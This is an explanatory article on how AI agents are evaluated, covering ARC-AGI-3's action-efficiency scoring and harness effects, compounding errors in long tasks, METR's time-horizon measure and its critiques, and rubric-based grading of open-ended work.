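The score is the agent's *relative human action efficiency*. Under the current rules, which appear in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a finished level scores

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. An unfinished level scores 0. If the agent finishes the first k of a game's n levels, its score for the game is the smaller of these two numbers:

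(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

(1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The first number is a ceiling, which keeps an agent from making up for unfinished levels by rushing through the early ones. The second is a weighted average in which level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Here is an invented game with six levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
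|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 40 | 160 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 50 | 250, unfinished | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.46 and the weights to 21, so the agent scores 30.8%, which is below the ceiling of 15/21, or 71.4%. The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper instead applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would raise this game's score to 31.6%.

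The agent finished five of the six levels but got less than a third of the points, partly because the scoring method squares the ratio of a person's action count to the agent's. The designers chose squaring because an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would otherwise receive half the credit, which they considered too generous. Without squaring, the agent would score 42.4% on this game.

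On official runs, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline on a level, as on level 6 in the example. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4%. But that reasoning covers only the level where the agent was stopped. An agent that needs six times the baseline to understand level 2 also never gets to try levels 3 to 6, which carry 86% of the weight in a six-level game.

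### What action counts capture and what they leave out

Counting actions measures how much experience an agent needs before it can win. In a trial competition in August 2025, both top entries tried as many actions as possible, hoping to find a winning combination. An agent that works this way may finish a level, but it will score close to zero.

The count includes both the actions used to learn how the game works and those used to carry out the plan. The foundation can estimate the two separately for people, because it also works out how few actions an expert would need. The official score doesn't separate them, so an agent that explores well but plans badly can score the same as one that does the opposite.

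Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so an agent can write its own copy of the game, try thousands of moves in the copy, and then play only the best ones in the real game. Only the moves in the real game affect its score. The human players had no scratch pad and could not run code. ARC Prize therefore treats results with coding tools as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

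The score also excludes cost, which ARC Prize reports alongside it. Astra's best run on the semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. People received roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

The score hardly distinguishes between systems that perform above the human level. A level score reaches its maximum when the agent uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise the score. In one set of runs, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

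*momom2's Shortform*, a forum critique, argues that the metric guarantees humans high scores and is close to a binary test of whether an agent matches the best human. The first complaint is partly right. The baseline player gets 100% by definition, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games. Someone who finishes every level with 44% more actions than the baseline also gets 48%. The second complaint is overstated, because the baseline is a middling finisher rather than the best one, and agents that use more actions still get partial credit.

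The partial credit matters less than the designers expected. ARC Prize now reports that once a leading model has worked out the mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The designers had thought AI systems would solve games but need far more actions than people. Most of the variation in scores between leading models probably comes from levels they didn't finish.

### Scores from March to December 2026

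Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games at launch, 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. An agent would score 0.43% on 55 six-level games if it finished the first level of five games at the human pace and no other levels.

By July, models were finishing more levels. In September, ARC Prize began to report results for two harnesses. With the standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, the model also uses its developer's features for managing long conversations. The table draws on ARC Prize's *Results* and on Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, who reports the figures the foundation released on December 4. All scores are for the semi-private games.

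| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The results page gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. The scores for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those from their adapter runs, so the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score too.

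The harness also affects the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points with the standard harness but trails it by 2.3 with adapters. With adapters, all four models score within 2.5 points of each other, so the test can barely rank them. Their scores with the standard harness span 31 points.

Comparing scores across the two columns can badly exaggerate progress. Many press reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

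Models that did well on the older ARC-AGI-2, a test made of single questions, scored much lower on the games. In ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on the games, while Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% and 30.2%. In November, the smaller Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Inferring a rule from chosen examples is evidently much easier for these models than finding the examples themselves, although a harness that limits memory also lowers the scores on the games.

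Entrants in the foundation's competition can't use the internet, so they rely on open models and limited hardware, and their agents play games the entrants have never seen. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Frieder's entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one graphics processor and nine hours of computing.

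### What the harness lets a model remember

Each grid in the games has 4,096 cells, and the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that limit holds only about 42 grids, while a single late level can take a person around 50 actions.

Bigio and Sanders describe a second limit in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes beside them, but it had to work out the game again each turn.

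OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. *Compaction* replaces old material with a summary when the conversation gets too long. With both settings, the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens, and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, which is still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

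This experiment gives one score for both changes together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra provide some evidence, because they cover six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
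| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the effort set to none, the model should have little or no private reasoning to retain, but the adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. For Astra, much of the benefit seems to come from keeping and summarizing the conversation, and less from keeping private reasoning.

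Oddly, Astra did better in the standard column with no reasoning effort than with low effort. One possible explanation is that without private reasoning, the model's reasoning appears in its visible replies, which the standard harness can carry over to the next turn. With low effort, some of that reasoning may become private, and the harness discards private reasoning. The run with no reasoning effort cost $49,791, the most of the six standard runs, which fits this explanation, but ARC Prize did not test it.

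More thinking per move also made the standard runs cheaper overall. The run at the maximum setting cost $26,098, about half as much as the one without reasoning. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times faster. Forgetting raises the cost of a run as well as lowering the score, because the model uses more tokens to rediscover what it already knew.

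When only notes carry over, the test also measures how well the agent writes notes. Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In a puzzle with extending arms, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the color of a part. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar but found Astra's notes more precise and denser in information.

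### Agents built for the games

Outside teams have gone further and written harnesses especially for ARC-AGI-3. They differ mainly in how they keep the history:

- The Duke harness, by Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University, lets the model run Python code to search and transform the record of its earlier actions.
- Arcgentica, by the company Symbolica AI, has a top-level agent that never touches the game. It sends subagents to play and receives short summaries from them.
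- Frieder's agent tests its guesses with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which survive when the conversation starts over.
- Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, introduced, has the model write the rules of each game as a program. The model checks the program against everything it has seen so far and then plans its moves inside it.

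GPT-5.6 Sol has played the same 25 public games under three conditions:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80% with a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. A second Schema result, 99% on the same games, used Claude Opus 4.8 first and the stronger Claude Fable 5 for the reruns. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games with NVIDIA's AVO, another agent system. People who build a harness for public games can study the games first, and the foundation has published a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves.

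To find out whether such harnesses work on unfamiliar games, the foundation hired researchers to build them around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones.

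The first of those two games supports a different conclusion. Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grids and choose sensible moves, so the text format had not caused its 0% score on that game. The conclusion about new games also looks too strong, because small open models with carefully built agents scored above 70% on hidden games in the competition. Those agents are still specialized, since their builders knew what kind of game to expect and Frieder also trained one submission by reinforcement learning. Their results don't show whether the designs would help with anything other than ARC-AGI-3.

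Published comparisons of whole harnesses show little about which parts matter. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design and training choices, and found no single component that explains it. However, all of the designs keep what the agent has learned in a form that outlasts the recent conversation.

### A common harness or the model's own

ARC Prize argues for a common harness partly because people who take the test at its center get no strategy or tools, and the foundation believes a generally intelligent system should manage without them too. If each provider supplied its own software, a higher score might come from the software rather than the model. A common harness also lets outsiders compare providers under the same conditions.

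OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and they keep that access in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. A customer who chooses a model by its standard score is relying on a test run with settings that OpenAI's products don't use.

The comparison with a human visitor supports OpenAI's side on this point. The human participants had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. A harness that erases a model's reasoning after every move makes the conditions less like the human test.

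A shared interface can also suit one provider better than another. ARC Prize answered OpenAI's July results by defending its standardized approach. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features of Claude's. If it had, part of Opus 5's 30.2% to 7.8% lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came from the interface.

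Adapters have the opposite weakness. Each provider's works differently, and ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves between moves. Each score therefore reflects a model together with its adapter, and when two scores differ, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the models. The boundary between model and harness is also becoming less fixed. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that providers would build the best ideas from outside harnesses into their own interfaces, and OpenAI's now has a setting for summarizing old context, which Arcgentica does with outside software.

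Since September, ARC Prize has reported both scores with labels, which seems right because they serve different purposes. The 99.9% is the relevant score for a company that will use Astra through OpenAI's interface. Testing whether one model explores better than another requires giving both the same memory, and the standard harness does that only if both models can work equally well from visible notes.

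### When a summary replaces the history

Compaction helped on ARC-AGI-3, but summaries can also hurt performance. Yen and colleagues tested this with retries on a single problem, replacing the earlier attempts in the prompt with a summary and keeping the model, feedback, grader and number of attempts the same.

| Benchmark | Pairs of runs | Change in success rate with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro (programming) | 800 | +1.8 points |
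| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 800 | +0.5 |
| AdvancedIF (instructions) | 200 | −0.5 |
| DKR (specialist tasks) | 180 | −6.1 |
| ResearchRubrics (research reports) | 180 | −7.2 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 360 | −14.4 |

In programming, the summary made almost no difference. The latest test results already show what is wrong, and the model can rewrite a short function from the task description. A medical answer has to meet many criteria at once, and an earlier attempt may have met some of them through its exact wording. If the summary leaves out this wording, the model has to find it again. Yen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the AdvancedIF results don't fit it well, since those answers also have to meet several criteria but hardly got worse. The pairs reuse the same tasks, so 360 pairs provide less evidence than 360 separate tasks would.

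These losses are consistent with OpenAI's result, because the summaries were compared with different alternatives. Yen and colleagues compared a summary with the complete history, which fit in the prompt. In ARC-AGI-3, the official harness deleted whatever didn't fit, and a summary preserves more than deletion does. Most memory systems in Continual Learning Bench also failed to beat the full history while it still fit in the prompt.

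For longer histories, an agent can keep a complete record of what it has seen and done outside the prompt and look up what it needs. Fox and colleagues won first place among the papers in the 2026 competition with an agent that uses code to search that record.

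## Long tasks in which errors carry forward

A complete record of an agent's work includes its mistakes. In a long task, those mistakes also stay in the work itself. For example, if a programmer copies a date column in the wrong format while moving an invoicing system to a new database, every report she later builds on that column will be wrong.

### If every step had to succeed

The simplest model of a long task assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before it, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing t steps is then p^t. An agent with a 99% success rate per step finishes 100 steps 36.6% of the time, and raising the rate to 99.5% increases this to 60.6%.

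To find the length H at which success falls to half, we solve p^H = 1/2, which gives

H = ln(1/2) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13.3% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 36.6% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 60.6% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 693 | 223 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% barely changes its score on single questions, but halving the error rate in this way doubles the length of task it can finish.

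Both assumptions fail in practice. Agents can recover from errors, for example by running the tests after each edit. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but repairs four out of five errors before they do harm, only 0.2% of its steps leave lasting damage. Its chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 36.6% to 81.9%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 346.

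Errors also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right in half of all tasks and 98.1% in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it finishes 52.6% of 100-step tasks, because its failures are concentrated in the tasks it is bad at. It finishes half of tasks that are about 115 steps long.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results for an agent running GPT-5 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed all six times on only one task in 64, so its successes were strongly clustered in particular tasks.

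Clustering between tasks makes success on long tasks more likely than p^t. But within a task, one error can make the next more likely, and the chance of success then falls faster as the task gets longer.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

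The first tests covered seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had kept its running total free of errors in less than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the model started out more accurate than that, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

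To confirm this, the researchers checked whether each turn added the right number to the model's own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure also declined. The growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it were both possible causes. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

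Both causes mattered. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 had almost no trouble with a correct history of that length, but they too did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. The small code models that did worse on a retry after seeing their own failed code showed a similar pattern.

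The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or they may have benefited because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Keeping only the most recent turns also helped models without reasoning, but this works only because each new total depends only on the last one. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results. Gemma3 improved at first and then ran out of context.

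Reasoning models can also do far more steps in a single turn. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple model, these results correspond to an accuracy per step of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude. That difference is too small for an ordinary question set to detect, but it lets GPT-5 handle a task five times as long.

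Adding numbers is very different from running a project, and an agent with Python would use a program to do the sum. To look for the same effect in more realistic settings, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because they include broad categories, such as plans that were too long because of earlier errors, and because nobody reran the tasks with the errors removed.

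### Instructions that arrive in pieces

An early wrong guess about what the user wants can also carry forward. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tests this by splitting complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards, which a simulated user reveals over several turns. The first shard gives the general request, such as a question about how long something will take, and each later shard adds one fact or condition.

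When models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, their scores fell by an average of 39% compared with receiving the whole instruction at once. Scores fell little when all the pieces came in one message, so the drop came from spreading the instruction over several turns, not from rewording it. Models often answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept that answer when new details contradicted it.

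The new programmer would make the same mistake if she heard that invoices show the wrong date and rewrote the date code for every customer before learning that only foreign customers were affected. Patching the rewrite might leave her with worse code than starting again. Real users often refine a request as they go, so the study's design is realistic in that respect. The models it tested are from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop may be quite different for current ones.

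### Extending one's own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own earlier design decisions. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests or their results.

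In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into the whole program at the start has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

The benchmark reports three scores. A checkpoint passes under the *strict* score if the code passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The *isolated* score leaves out the earlier tests. The *core* score covers only the behavior that the current specification states or shows directly.

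| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |

None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of even one problem. GPT-5.5's code passed all the tests, old and new, at 29 checkpoints. At another 26 it passed all the new tests but failed at least one old test, and at the remaining 141 it failed at least one new test. Most of the failures therefore involved the current feature, although a bad design from an earlier checkpoint may have made that feature harder to add.

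The isolated score also doesn't show when an old feature broke. An old test may fail because the agent made a mistake three checkpoints ago or because its latest edit broke something that used to work.

Across the models, the share of checkpoints passing the core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The drop may reflect accumulating damage, but later checkpoints may also be harder. Orlanski and colleagues cite another benchmark, EvoClaw, in which agents' code carried over through 98 milestones and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

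They also measured whether the code itself got worse. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. Each function has a mass of

C × √L

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. Functions with C above 10 count as overly complex. For example, a program with one function of 100 lines and 16 paths (mass 160) and four functions of 25 lines and 4 paths (mass 20 each) has an erosion of 160/240, or 67%.

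Agents' code averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 public Python projects. Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the projects' histories. The agents' code also deteriorated about five times faster per step, but that comparison is less fair because each checkpoint adds a feature, while many changes to an established project are small.

Messy code does not clearly explain the failed checkpoints. With instructions to avoid common kinds of bloat, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The 14.8% came from the model's best run with plain instructions, so the comparison somewhat favors those instructions. Even so, cleaner code brought no visible benefit within eight checkpoints, though it might matter more over years of maintenance.

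A newer benchmark, *FeatureArc* (2026), takes its stages from the real history of a single feature in a code repository. It also hides its tests from the agent, but the agent works in one continuous session, so it can both read its earlier code and remember why it wrote that code.

### Three ways to score partial progress

The simplest way to score a long task is to check only the final outcome. This matches what the customer cares about and doesn't penalize an agent for making a mistake and repairing it. But an agent that failed at the first step gets the same zero as one that failed at the last.

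Milestone scoring gives credit for each stage the agent completes, but evaluators must decide how to score stages that depend on earlier ones. Under SlopCodeBench's strict score, one unrepaired bug can make the agent fail every later checkpoint, and the interview benchmark described earlier gives no credit for a requirement unless its prerequisites are met. Both rules count an early mistake several times. Milestones can also penalize an agent that takes a different but valid route.

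Neither method shows whether a later stage failed because the agent was bad at it or because it started from broken work. To find out, a tester can restart the agent from a correct intermediate state and have it do only the next stage. Suppose two agents move the invoicing system to a new database. In the second stage they convert the dates, and in the third they rewrite the reports that use them. Over many runs, the results for the third stage might be:

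| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports work in a full run | 40% | 40% |
| Reports work after a restart with correct dates | 90% | 45% |
| Loss from inherited errors | 50 points | 5 points |
| Loss from the third stage itself | 10 points | 55 points |

The agents have the same milestone score for the reports but need different remedies. Agent A can write reports and mostly needs to get the earlier stages right. Agent B would fail more than half the time even if all the dates were correct.

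Sinha and colleagues did essentially the same thing when they replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones. Restarts are easy in their task because a program can calculate the right total for any turn. In software, someone has to write a correct version of the code for every stage, and an agent may struggle with code it didn't write for reasons unrelated to the next feature. The measured loss from inherited errors can then be too small, or even negative.

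Orlanski and colleagues reject restarts for their benchmark because replacing the agent's code removes the link between its early decisions and its later problems. That is a good reason to keep the full run, since a benchmark made only of restarts would never measure the harm done by a poor design. Restarts can still serve as a second measurement. As with stateful and stateless runs on related problems, the informative number is the difference between the two runs.

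### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is awkward outside artificial tasks, because one agent may write a program in a single command while another takes fifty. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
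2. The agent attempts every task several times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success declines. With h at two hours and b at 1, an agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. If success depended on independent steps and the number of steps grew in proportion to human time, the same agent would complete only 6% of eight-hour tasks.

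The horizon is not the time an agent spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

These estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the one for Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR corrected a calculation error in March 2026, so its current figures for the older models differ somewhat.

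| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is wide because the test had few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

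More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's newest results, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones added. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and a little over four months since 2023. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates,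 so the work-week figure is less certain than the trend.

### Objections and replies

One objection to the scale is that equal multiples of human time aren't equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time doesn't mean that AI is improving at a constant rate in any other sense.

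The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons with the uncertainty in those times included, which widens the intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moves by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR assigned its best contractors to the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether it did.

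The choice of tasks matters more for the trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR accepts that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks and considers the new set an improvement.

A 50% success rate is too low for most uses. Under the simple model of independent steps, an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have a 99% horizon of only about four minutes. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It also reports an 80% horizon, which has followed a very similar trend.

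Horizons also don't show why models fail at long tasks. A ten-hour task has more steps than a one-hour task, but it may also require skills the shorter one doesn't. METR excludes work that is long only because it is repetitive, and would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The time horizon therefore measures difficulty, and it could rise because models have better skills, make fewer slips or recover from them better.

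The most common complaint is that people read too much into the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share it often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are for someone new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish an eight-hour task much faster. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

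Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he finds horizons 33 and 41 times shorter than the chart would suggest for the same models. The suggested horizons are Naam's estimates from the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities, not METR's measurements, so part of the gap may come from that conversion.

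The open-ended tasks in METR's November update are partly a response to such complaints. In one, models design a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks like this, and the scores depend on the graders' judgment.

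## Grading answers that have no answer key

METR's researchers had to score those evaluation designs themselves because no program can distinguish a useful design from a useless one. Much of the work people want from AI is like this. A research report or a delivery plan can be good in many ways, so nobody can list all the right answers in advance. Evaluators use four main methods to grade such work.

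| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | A program runs the work and checks what it does | They check only what someone thought to test |
| Rubric | A person or model marks each criterion as met or not met | It ignores whatever the criteria leave out |
| Pairwise preference | A person or model picks the better of two answers | It doesn't show whether either answer is good enough |
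| Numerical outcome | A program measures a result, such as the length of a delivery route, and compares it with a reference | The score depends on the choice of reference |

Pairwise preference works well for comparing two finished systems but poorly for retries. Seq@K needs a verdict after every attempt, and ranking one answer above another doesn't determine when to stop.

### One report under several pass rules

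Suppose the new programmer's company wants to replace the database behind its invoices, and three AI systems each write a short report on the options. The rubric has six criteria worth 20 points in total, and a false figure loses 3 points.

| Criterion | Points | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares at least three databases (mandatory) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the yearly cost of each (mandatory) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
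| Recommends one and explains why (mandatory) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Estimates how long the move would take | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Covers the legal rules on keeping old invoices | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives a source for every figure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty: contains a false figure | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| **Score** | **20** | **16 (80%)** | **17 (85%)** | **14 (70%)** |

Report B has the most points. If a report needs 75% to pass, A and B pass and C fails. But Yen and colleagues use stricter rules for two of their benchmarks. On ResearchRubrics, an answer must meet every mandatory criterion and have no penalties, so only C would pass. On HealthBench, an answer must score at least 75% and pass separate checks on negative criteria and safety. If false figures fail one of those checks, only A would pass.

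The right rule depends on how the manager will use the report. A manager who plans to edit it would probably prefer B, which needs only one correction, but C would be safer for one who will act on it without reading it first.

Thresholds can also change a ranking when every criterion is optional. Say system X scores 70% on every report, while system Y scores 90% on half of them and 40% on the rest. X has the higher average, 70% to 65%. With a threshold of 60%, X passes every time and Y passes half the time. With a threshold of 75%, X never passes and Y still passes half the time.

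### Checking a model grader against experts

Rubrics take a lot of labor to apply. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written summaries of medical searches, used GPT-4.1 to give verdicts on 41,180 criteria, each in a separate request. Before relying on a grader like this, evaluators compare its verdicts with those of people.

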